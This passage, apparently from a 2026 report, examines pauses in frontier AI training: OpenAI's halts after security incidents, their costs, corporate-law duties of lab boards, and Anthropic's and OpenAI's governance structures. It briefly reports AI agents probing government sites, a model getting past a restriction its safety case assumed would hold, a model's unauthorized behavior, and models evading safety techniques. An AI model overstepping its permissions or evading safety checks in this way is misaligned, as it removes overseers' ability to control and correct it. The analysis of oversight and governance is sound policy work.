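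The September pause was broader. OpenAI first stopped the training run in which the incident had occurred. It then decided to halt all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the security gap was closed and had tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, or 11 days. The wider halt probably lasted only about six days, since Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates that decision to Friday, September 25.

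No government required this pause, and OpenAI announced both training pauses as company decisions. The US government openly opposed slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said earlier that month that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause." In the week of OpenAI's halt, Trump told reporters the country would not be "putting on brakes."

The work OpenAI did during the August pause may have made it quicker to react without making its systems secure. It used those two weeks to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, but about a month later, in the September incident, a model still got past a restriction that OpenAI, in its safety case, had assumed would hold. OpenAI stopped that run on the day of the incident, whereas before the Hugging Face break-in its staff had missed warning signs for months, according to Forlini's report.

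Three days after the wider halt, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont called the release delayed, while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, called it canceled. Both could be true if OpenAI dropped this version and planned to release an improved one. The decision came the day before Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference, an obvious occasion for presenting a new model.

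Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on October 24, more than three weeks after training restarted. A rival whose own pause depended on OpenAI's would have needed a faster source of information.

### What the delays cost

Few of these costs have been estimated in dollars. Experts told Fortune in early August that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which is a small sum for a company of its size. That estimate leaves out the cost of the pause itself. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* also announced that the company had joined an AI infrastructure project of about eight gigawatts in southern Ohio, with a $40 million community fund. OpenAI was preparing for far more computing while it slowed some training.

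Lost time matters more than these sums. If a lab three months ahead of its nearest rival stops all progress for 11 days while the rival continues, it loses about an eighth of its lead. A separate two-week stop would bring the total to 25 days, or a little over a quarter of the lead. OpenAI must have lost less than this, because much of its work continued during both pauses.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20 percent overhead and may delay the company more than the pauses did. If that overhead applied to all of a lab's computing, the same machines would complete 1/1.2, or 83 percent, as much work, which is like losing two months every year. If it applied to half, the loss would be about one month. The real figure depends on how much of its work OpenAI monitors, and the overhead varies widely between tasks. But a lab can evidently accept a permanent slowdown of this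 size without calling it a pause, and a rival that skips the monitoring gains the same advantage as one that keeps training during a halt.

There is little sign that OpenAI lost customers. Siddiqui reported that about a week after Astra's release, demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep capacity for existing ones. The company was then visibly losing more sales to a shortage of computing power than it had to the earlier delay. Chips cannot train a new model and serve customers at the same time, so a company short of computing power could recover part of the cost of a training pause by moving some of its training chips to its products.

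Release dates are less reassuring evidence, because a pause in training doesn't affect them until months later. OpenAI could release Sol and Luna during its September training pause because it had already developed them. In early December 2026, it was still too soon to see the full commercial effect of the pauses that summer and autumn.

### Short pauses and long ones

The training halts of 2026 were brief. OpenAI halted training after incidents but kept selling its existing products. Anthropic's six-week delay is longer, but its current models also remain available. Google before ChatGPT and Anthropic in 2022 each waited a year or more, but neither had a large chatbot business to lose at the time. No frontier lab with millions of users has stopped improving its models for as long as six months.

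A six-month pause would probably do a lab much more than 13 times the harm of a two-week pause. A short pause can fit between two releases, and customers may not notice it. OpenAI released or planned new models every few weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a six-month pause would mean missing several launches in a row while competitors continued. Customers who forgive one late upgrade might leave after the third. A lab with a three-month lead would still be ahead after an 11-day pause, but three months behind after a six-month one. It might also need new money from investors before it could catch up.

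The labs chose when to pause and for how long, and presumably chose pauses they could withstand. OpenAI came through 11 days without obvious damage, which shows that the smallest pauses are less harmful to a lab than talk of an all-or-nothing race implies, but not how large a pause a lab could withstand. The halts were also too short to test whether rivals would follow. If the wider September pause began when Condon reported, competitors had less than a week to learn of it, decide whether to join and stop their own training before OpenAI started again.

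OpenAI also had a fairly clear way to decide when to restart. It had stopped in September to close a particular security gap, and its engineers could test whether they had closed it. A lab that paused until it knew how to align much more capable models would have no comparable test, and its managers would face pressure to resume every time a rival released something new. Condon reported that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. If its engineers cannot fix the next problem in a few weeks, the company will have to decide how much longer it can wait.

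## Does company law oblige directors to keep releasing?

A common argument holds that a lab's board could not approve a pause of several months, because the law makes it pursue profit:

1. Directors have a legal duty to serve their company's stockholders.
2. A pause costs the stockholders money.
3. Directors therefore may not order a pause.

Directors of an ordinary American company must serve its stockholders' long-term interests, and a pause that loses money this year may save more later. Even a pause that proves to be an expensive mistake is usually lawful, because courts rarely ask whether a business decision was the most profitable one available.

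The state that charters a company sets its directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations, as are roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026). Meta was also one when a Delaware court ruled on its directors' duties in 2024. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas that year. In 2025 Texas added protection for directors' business decisions to its statutes and let listed companies bar stockholders with stakes of up to 3 percent from suing on the company's behalf. A Texas corporation's board is probably at least as free to pause as a Delaware corporation's.

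### What directors owe, and to whom

Lawyers call the duties of care and loyalty fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide, and courts find a breach only if the directors were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), an opinion dismissing a stockholder's suit against Meta's directors, explains in detail whom these duties serve. Travis Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate cases, confirmed that directors must try to make their own company more valuable for its stockholders. But they must do so over a long horizon, because stockholders' money normally stays in the company indefinitely and the company has no end date.

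Directors may therefore give up revenue this quarter to benefit the company over the next decade, as they do whenever they pay for research. They may also consider people who own no shares. In the Meta case, the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors "can and should" consider how a decision affects the economy and society when judging what will make the company more valuable. A company that harms the public so badly that it becomes a pariah will not create lasting value for its owners. But directors of an ordinary company may protect the public only as a means to that value, for example because a disaster would ruin the business, and not simply because the public deserves protection.

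### Why courts defer

Laster separates the standard of conduct, which describes what directors should do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies afterwards. The standard of review is usually much more forgiving. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery said it will leave a decision alone if the decision can be attributed to "any rational business purpose."

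A stockholder can overcome the presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, were not fully informed or did not act in good faith. If the stockholder succeeds, the directors must prove that the decision was entirely fair, which is far harder. A lab's board could lose its protection if most of its members owned stakes in a rival that would profit from the pause, or if they approved a long halt in ten minutes without asking what it would cost the company. The board would not lose that protection merely because it overestimated the danger.

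A stockholder would also struggle to get that far. The losses from a bad pause fall on the company, so the right to sue belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to use it. To sue on the company's behalf, a stockholder usually has to show that too few directors could consider the claim impartially. Most large companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones.

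### From Ford to craigslist

People who think the law demands maximum profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court case. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company was earning large profits. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of his cars, and he spoke of spreading the benefits of the industry to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan judges held that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders," a passage the Delaware court quoted again in 2024. They ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million but refused to stop the new plant, saying that judges are not business experts.

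The eBay case is more relevant to technology companies. Craigslist, a classified advertising website, charged for very few of its ads. Its controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, feared that eBay, which owned a minority of the shares, would gain control after their deaths and start charging for more. In 2008 they adopted a rights plan, a takeover defense that made it very expensive for eBay to buy more shares or to sell its stake in one piece. The court canceled the plan. The two men had openly said that craigslist should not try to maximize stockholders' wealth, and they had made no serious attempt to show that its public-service culture led to profit. The court held that because they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for all its stockholders.

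However, the court did not order craigslist to charge for anything. It examined the rights plan more strictly than an ordinary business decision because directors can misuse takeover defenses to keep control. The court said that for ordinary decisions, it would not question a rational belief that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture would ultimately benefit stockholders.

Directors therefore get into trouble when they disclaim stockholder value, but seldom when they explain how a costly choice serves it. A board that announced a pause and said it didn't care that investors would be worse off would risk losing in court, as craigslist's directors did. A board that explained how an accident, a loss of trust or a government ban could damage the company would be much safer. This encourages directors to describe a moral decision in commercial terms, but they have to believe what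 they say. In the craigslist case, the court concluded that Newmark and Buckmaster had disguised their resentment of eBay as a defense of craigslist's culture.

The law is stricter when a company is up for sale. In *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors who are selling the company to the highest bidder must get the best price for its stockholders. If a lab's board had decided on a cash sale, it could not accept $90 billion from a careful rival over $100 billion from a reckless one. The rule limits a lab that wants to leave the race by selling itself, but it does not apply to a lab that stays independent and delays a model.

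### When ignoring a warning is riskier

Directors can also breach their duties by doing too little about danger. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, they must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's main risks. They breach this duty if they set up no system for reporting those risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Such claims rarely succeed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a description of Caremark as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. But several recent claims have survived the first attempt to dismiss them, in cases where the company's core product turned out to be unsafe.

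*Marchand v. Barnhill* concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a deadly listeria outbreak in 2015. The company had sanitation manuals and outside audits, and managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found these measures insufficient, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board itself had no way of monitoring food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no schedule of reports, and its minutes showed no discussion of repeated positive tests for the bacteria. By the same reasoning, a lab's safety team, published framework and outside testers might not protect its directors if safety results never reached the board.

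The Boeing case shows that directors who ignore safety warnings can be sued. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let stockholders sue the directors for failing to oversee safety properly before the first crash, in October 2018, and for ignoring red flags between the two crashes, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) stresses that the ruling exposed even independent directors, who had no management role, to possible personal liability. The plaintiffs accused the board of a misplaced focus on rapid production, according to JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. The case settled for $237.5 million before trial, so no court decided whether the directors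 had breached their duties.

A lab that rushed out a model to beat a rival, after its staff had warned that the model could escape or be stolen, could face a similar complaint. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that boards already risk Caremark claims if their companies deploy self-improving AI. The D&O Diary argues more broadly that the duty of oversight fills the gap left by Congress, which has passed no comprehensive AI law. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, also says the implications for boards are far-reaching.

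These arguments go further than the decided cases. Ice cream and aircraft makers operate under detailed safety laws, and the strongest oversight claims allege that directors neglected such laws. Courts are more lenient about ordinary business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. It said the law lets directors take risks "without the debilitating fear that they will be held personally liable." A judge might treat the danger from a new AI model as an ordinary business risk, unless a statute covered it or the threat to life was as obvious as it was at Boeing. Even if courts accepted the broader arguments, directors would not normally have to pause. A board that heard the warning, questioned the safety team and decided in good faith to go ahead would probably have met its duty.

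If a law requires a delay, directors' duty to a Delaware company requires them to wait, even if the profit from an early release would exceed the fine. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a director cannot be loyal to a company while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law." For example, if a statute prohibited releasing a model until an outside test was complete, directors could not knowingly release it early to earn $2 billion and treat a $10 million fine as a business expense.

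### A three-month delay

Suppose that no law settles the matter, and a lab's safety team asks the board to delay a model for three months, which would cost the company $2 billion. The team estimates that releasing now carries a 3 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company $100 billion, and it expects the extra work to remove that risk. The expected loss from the accident is 0.03 × $100 billion, or $3 billion. The delay therefore leaves stockholders $1 billion better off on average, and a board that cared only about money should approve it.

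Now suppose the accident would do the same total harm, but outsiders would bear $95 billion of it. The company's own expected loss is then 0.03 × $5 billion, or $0.15 billion. On these figures, the delay costs stockholders $1.85 billion more than it saves them, so there is no financial case for it.

| The company's share of a $100 billion accident | Its expected loss at a 3% chance | Chance of an accident above which the delay pays |
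|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3 billion | 2% |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 4% |
| $5 billion | $0.15 billion | 40% |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. The rows differ only in the company's share of the cost of any harm, which depends largely on what the law makes it pay to others.

Even in the last row, a court would probably defer to a board that chose to wait. The 3 percent figure is an estimate, and a judge has no better way of making one. The calculation also leaves out benefits that are hard to price, such as keeping the trust of customers and staff or avoiding a government ban on the lab's other models. If the lab is worth $900 billion, those benefits would have to raise its value by only about 0.2 percent to cover the $1.85 billion shortfall. A stockholder would find it hard to prove that no rational director could expect a gain of that size.

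The same deference would protect a board that considered the warning and released the model anyway. Waiting would have cost $2 billion and avoided an expected $3 billion of harm, counting everyone's losses. Company law allows directors of an ordinary company to be more careful than profit requires, but it doesn't oblige them to be.

What protects the directors in either case is evidence that they took the decision seriously. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes the court's view that it could reasonably infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist." In other words, if the papers show no discussion of safety, a judge may assume at an early stage that there was none. The lab's board should therefore record:

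- what the safety team reported, including its evidence and how uncertain it was
- the estimated cost of the delay and of an accident, with the company's share of each
- the alternatives, such as a shorter delay or a release to vetted customers only
- how the directors expect the choice to serve the company's long-term value
- any director's conflict of interest, and how the board dealt with it
- what would end the delay, and when the board will review it

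In March 2025, Delaware amended its corporate law to limit most stockholder inspections to documents such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. These formal records now matter more because stockholders will less often obtain internal emails to supplement them. The amendment also made it easier for companies to shield deals with their own directors or controlling stockholders from challenge. Both changes tend to make directors harder to sue, but neither altered the business judgment rule or the duty to oversee risks.

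### If the company is a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom than the lab in this example. Both are public benefit corporations, so their directors do not have to justify every public benefit by its value to stockholders. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter (section 362), and its directors must balance that benefit with the interests of stockholders and of people whom the company's conduct materially affects (section 365).

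In the last row of the table, a PBC's board could count the $95 billion of harm to outsiders directly. It could approve the delay because $3 billion of expected harm outweighs a $2 billion cost, even if the stockholders never recovered the money. It could also give this reason openly, which would cause trouble for an ordinary company. But the statute does not set the weight of each interest, so the board could instead decide that the stockholders' $2 billion mattered more.

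Section 365 protects directors however they balance the competing interests. A decision satisfies their duties if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance properly by directors without a conflict does not count as bad faith or disloyalty in deciding whether they must pay damages. Directors would therefore rarely have to pay if the charter contains the usual exemption for careless decisions.

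The public cannot enforce the balance. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a lab worth $900 billion, listing would cut the minimum stake from $18 billion to $2 million.

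A listing would therefore allow many more investors to sue. They might do so because the company had neglected safety or because it had paused for too long. In either case, the court would still apply the test in section 365, which is lenient towards directors. As of August 2026, the code listed no amendments to sections 365 and 367 since 2020, so Delaware's recent changes had not altered these rules.

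### Investors who own the whole market

The stockholder in the Meta case argued that directors should serve stockholders' interests as owners of the whole market. Most investors in large companies own many others too, often through index funds. If one company profits by harming the rest of the economy, these investors may lose more elsewhere than they gain.

The argument applies well to the three-month delay. A fund that owns 1 percent of every listed company, including the lab, would bear $20 million of the delay's $2 billion cost. If the accident's whole $100 billion cost fell on listed companies, the delay would save the fund $30 million on average. If customers turned to listed rivals during the delay, and those rivals picked up half of the lab's lost profit, the fund would lose only $10 million. The argument is weaker when the harm consists of deaths or other losses that do not show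 up in share prices.

Laster rejected this as an account of the law. Directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in the company they direct, and he saw no good reason to change that rule. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that competitors could raise the value of a diversified portfolio by cutting output and raising prices, which would harm everyone else. A joint pause could have a similar effect if it let several labs charge more for their existing models, even if it also improved safety. It would also raise antitrust questions.

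Other scholars see more room for such investors within the existing rules. The Court of Chancery noted in the Meta opinion Jeffrey Gordon's argument that the business judgment rule would protect directors who did what diversified investors wanted. John Coffee adds that charter exemptions would help if the directors were independent and could offer a credible business reason. The court also accepted that a company could write the broader aim into its charter, for instance by limiting itself to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the whole economy. Investors can therefore press for a pause even though directors have no duty to act for the whole market.

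But their influence depends on votes. Institutions held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, but Mark Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes while owning 13.6 percent of the equity. In 2022 Meta's board opposed four stockholder proposals about wider harms, one of which asked for a report on how putting the company's own returns first might hurt diversified investors.

### Freedom that boards may not use

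Legal scholars disagree more about whether company law can make AI safer than about whether directors may pause. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2015 that directors must treat stockholders' welfare as their only end and that society should limit the harm companies do to others mainly through regulation. Since leaving the bench, he has shown more sympathy for reforming company law itself, including wider use of PBCs. Laster shares Strine's earlier view that state corporate law is a poor tool for controlling harm, partly because companies that disliked stricter duties could incorporate elsewhere.

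Critics of the AI companies doubt that a different legal form will be enough to ensure safety. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines the risk of "amoral drift," in which a company slides toward pure profit-seeking even if many of its owners want something else. It suggests that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may be poorly suited to preventing unsafe decisions. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* makes a similar point about OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The mission should take priority in safety decisions, but in other decisions much depends on how directors balance it against profit.

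These doubts concern what boards will want to do. The law would let nearly any careful, well-informed board delay a dangerous model, but it doesn't remove the pressures on directors. Stockholders can replace them, investors can refuse to fund the next data center, and directors who own stock lose money when the share price falls. Meta required its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock. Courts generally treat such a holding as a sign that directors share the stockholders' interests, but it also gives each director a financial reason to vote against a long pause.

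## Do special corporate structures make a pause easier?

Stockholders can often replace directors who order a long pause. A lab can protect its directors from this by letting someone other than investors choose them. OpenAI does this through a nonprofit foundation and Anthropic through a trust. Google, Meta and SpaceX have conventional structures, but one or two people hold so many votes that outside investors have little say either.

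| Lab | Who can stop a release | Who can remove those people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive, or the board above him | A trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, or a safety committee of the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, which also appoints every director of the company |
| Google DeepMind | Its own head, Google's management or Alphabet's board | In practice Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half of Alphabet's votes |
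| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Nobody without his consent |

### Anthropic's trust, founders and staff

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that Anthropic wanted a legal structure that could commit it to safety while letting investors profit. Anthropic first became a public benefit corporation and then added the Trust.

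Many details became public only when the company prepared to sell shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document a company files before its first public share sale, is dated October 26. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange two days later. Anthropic now has five classes of stock:

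| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
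| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms. In October 2026 four seats were filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model was.

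The Trust also has no direct power to order a pause. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. To get a pause, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the four directors they elect, who would then have to outvote the other three and instruct the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that he had seen no explicit rule that a dangerous release must go to the board.

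A single vacancy can cost the Trust its board majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. If the Trust's three directors had wanted a pause and the other three had not, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have decided.

Other people at Anthropic can also overrule the Trust, though not all the terms are public. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The pseudonymous writer loops found no such provision in the charter that preceded the listing and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article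 in Bilanz, called the Trust opaque for the same reason. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees would presumably vote their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

The Trust can therefore protect a pause from outside investors, but probably not from founders and staff who oppose it together. Founders and staff own stock and would lose money if a pause lowered its price. But they are also likely to learn of a danger first, and some joined Anthropic because of its safety promises.

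The founders' control also has limits. If most of them cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A serious quarrel among the founders about a pause could therefore let ordinary stockholders choose three directors. Unlike the Trust's share, which has no expiry date, the Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover slower.

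### What Anthropic told its investors

People who bought Anthropic's shares can't easily claim they expected an ordinary company, because Anthropic states on the cover of its S-1 that it is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Like any PBC, it promises to weigh its mission against profit, but not to always put the mission first. Anthropic also warns that holders of Class A shares will generally not affect the outcome of any vote.

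Anthropic was equally open about danger, warning in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

The S-1 is less encouraging about slowing down. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic declines to slow down alone, and its core business plan is to "close the loop," so that AI does the research that produces better AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that holds this view has a strong commercial reason to avoid any long halt in automated research, which is also the work researchers fear most.

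Companies list in such filings nearly everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning about rivals is therefore weak evidence of how the board would choose in a crisis. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay in the same month it listed its shares, so the listing evidently did not rule out a short unilateral pause.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

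OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which kept control when the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 percent of the equity but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the conversion and obtained written commitments before agreeing not to oppose it. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued over the plan, but in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it before trial. The commitments are therefore the main source of the special duties that OpenAI's directors now have.

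One of OpenAI's undertakings goes well beyond the ordinary law of PBCs. On questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, an ordinary PBC's board could prioritize avoiding the stockholders' $2 billion loss, but OpenAI's directors would have to disregard that loss.

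This rule removes a financial excuse for racing but leaves a strategic one. A director could sincerely believe that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and vote against a pause for the sake of the mission. The rule also applies only when directors recognize that a decision concerns safety. A launch date or computing budget may look like ordinary business, even though it determines how much time remains for testing.

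The second safeguard is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, it can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can act on a particular model, whereas Anthropic's Trust would have to work through directors. However, its explicit power to halt covers only releases, so it can pause deployment but might need the support of management or the board to pause training.

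To stop a release, the committee also has to overrule a decision that someone else has already made. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a person he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and an approved release goes ahead unless the committee steps in.

Its independence depends on who sits on the Foundation's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she said it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Some directors sit only on the Foundation's board, including the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. Another is Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher and former Anthropic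 trustee, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote.

OpenAI also has outside enforcers that Anthropic lacks. Attorneys general can go to court if a charity abandons its purpose, and they can cite the undertakings. At Anthropic, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission. An attorney general still has limited influence over a release decision, because a lawsuit takes months and OpenAI discloses little about how it makes decisions.

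### Labs under one or two owners

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no trust or foundation above them. Their owners rely on shares with extra votes, which are common in the technology industry. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to figures that Lichtenberg quotes from the finance professor Jay Ritter.

These companies could pause faster than the others if their owners wanted to. Zuckerberg could stop Meta's frontier training for a year and remain chief executive, as long as he did not breach his legal duties. But nobody can make him stop, however alarmed Meta's safety staff or other directors are.

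DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure so that a profit-seeking parent would not have sole control of very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year.

A lab can also give up a special structure. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but CNBC later reported that it had dropped this status by May 2024.

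### Five days in November 2023

Such a structure faced its hardest test so far at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had the formal power to do this. Investors and employees had no votes, and no court reversed the decision. Four days later, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

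The directors lost because other people controlled things that OpenAI needed:

- **Staff.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.
- **A partner.** Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him.
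- **Investors.** They could not remove the directors but could refuse to provide more money, and they pressed for Altman's return.

Microsoft's offer to hire the researchers was the most serious problem for a board that might have wanted to slow AI down. The directors had power over the company, but they could not have stopped the researchers from taking what they knew to Microsoft and continuing similar work there, outside the nonprofit's control.

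The episode is only indirect evidence about a pause, because an independent review found that the board dismissed the chief executive over a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The directors also explained themselves badly, so staff had little reason to accept losing a popular leader and a large payment. A board that paused training after a visible accident, kept the chief executive and moved researchers to other projects would probably meet less resistance. That 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" suggests some staff would even welcome such a pause.

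Still, the crisis makes it hard to believe that a trust could impose a long pause on an unwilling company. At Anthropic, the Trust would face founders who choose three directors and employees who could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. If Mowshowitz is right, those two groups could overrule the Trust by voting, so they would not need to make threats.

### Pressures that need no legal duty

Investors who cannot vote can still sell their shares or decline to buy more. Because frontier labs need so much money, this gives investors influence even where founders control every vote. In October, Reuters reported on KSL's website that Meta, which Zuckerberg controls, was considering a $95 billion share sale to expand its AI work.

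Anthropic's IPO was the largest on record, raising $81.3 billion compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Including a private sale to seven technology companies and an option for extra shares, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after costs, Zinner reports. Its final prospectus lists about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that total is due in the 12 months after September 30.

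Those bills continue during a pause. They average about $1.36 billion a week, so roughly $8 billion would fall due over a six-week delay. A lab can use many of the same chips to serve customers, so the money is not necessarily wasted. Anthropic seems to need the chips. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss. A training pause might reduce that expense for a while.

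The new money makes a short pause easier to afford. The $117 billion would cover the year's commitments with about $46 billion left over, before counting any revenue, and Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion before the offering. A pause of several months would therefore not bankrupt Anthropic. However, Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $800 billion in later years, which makes sense only if it grows quickly. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to only $68 billion a year.

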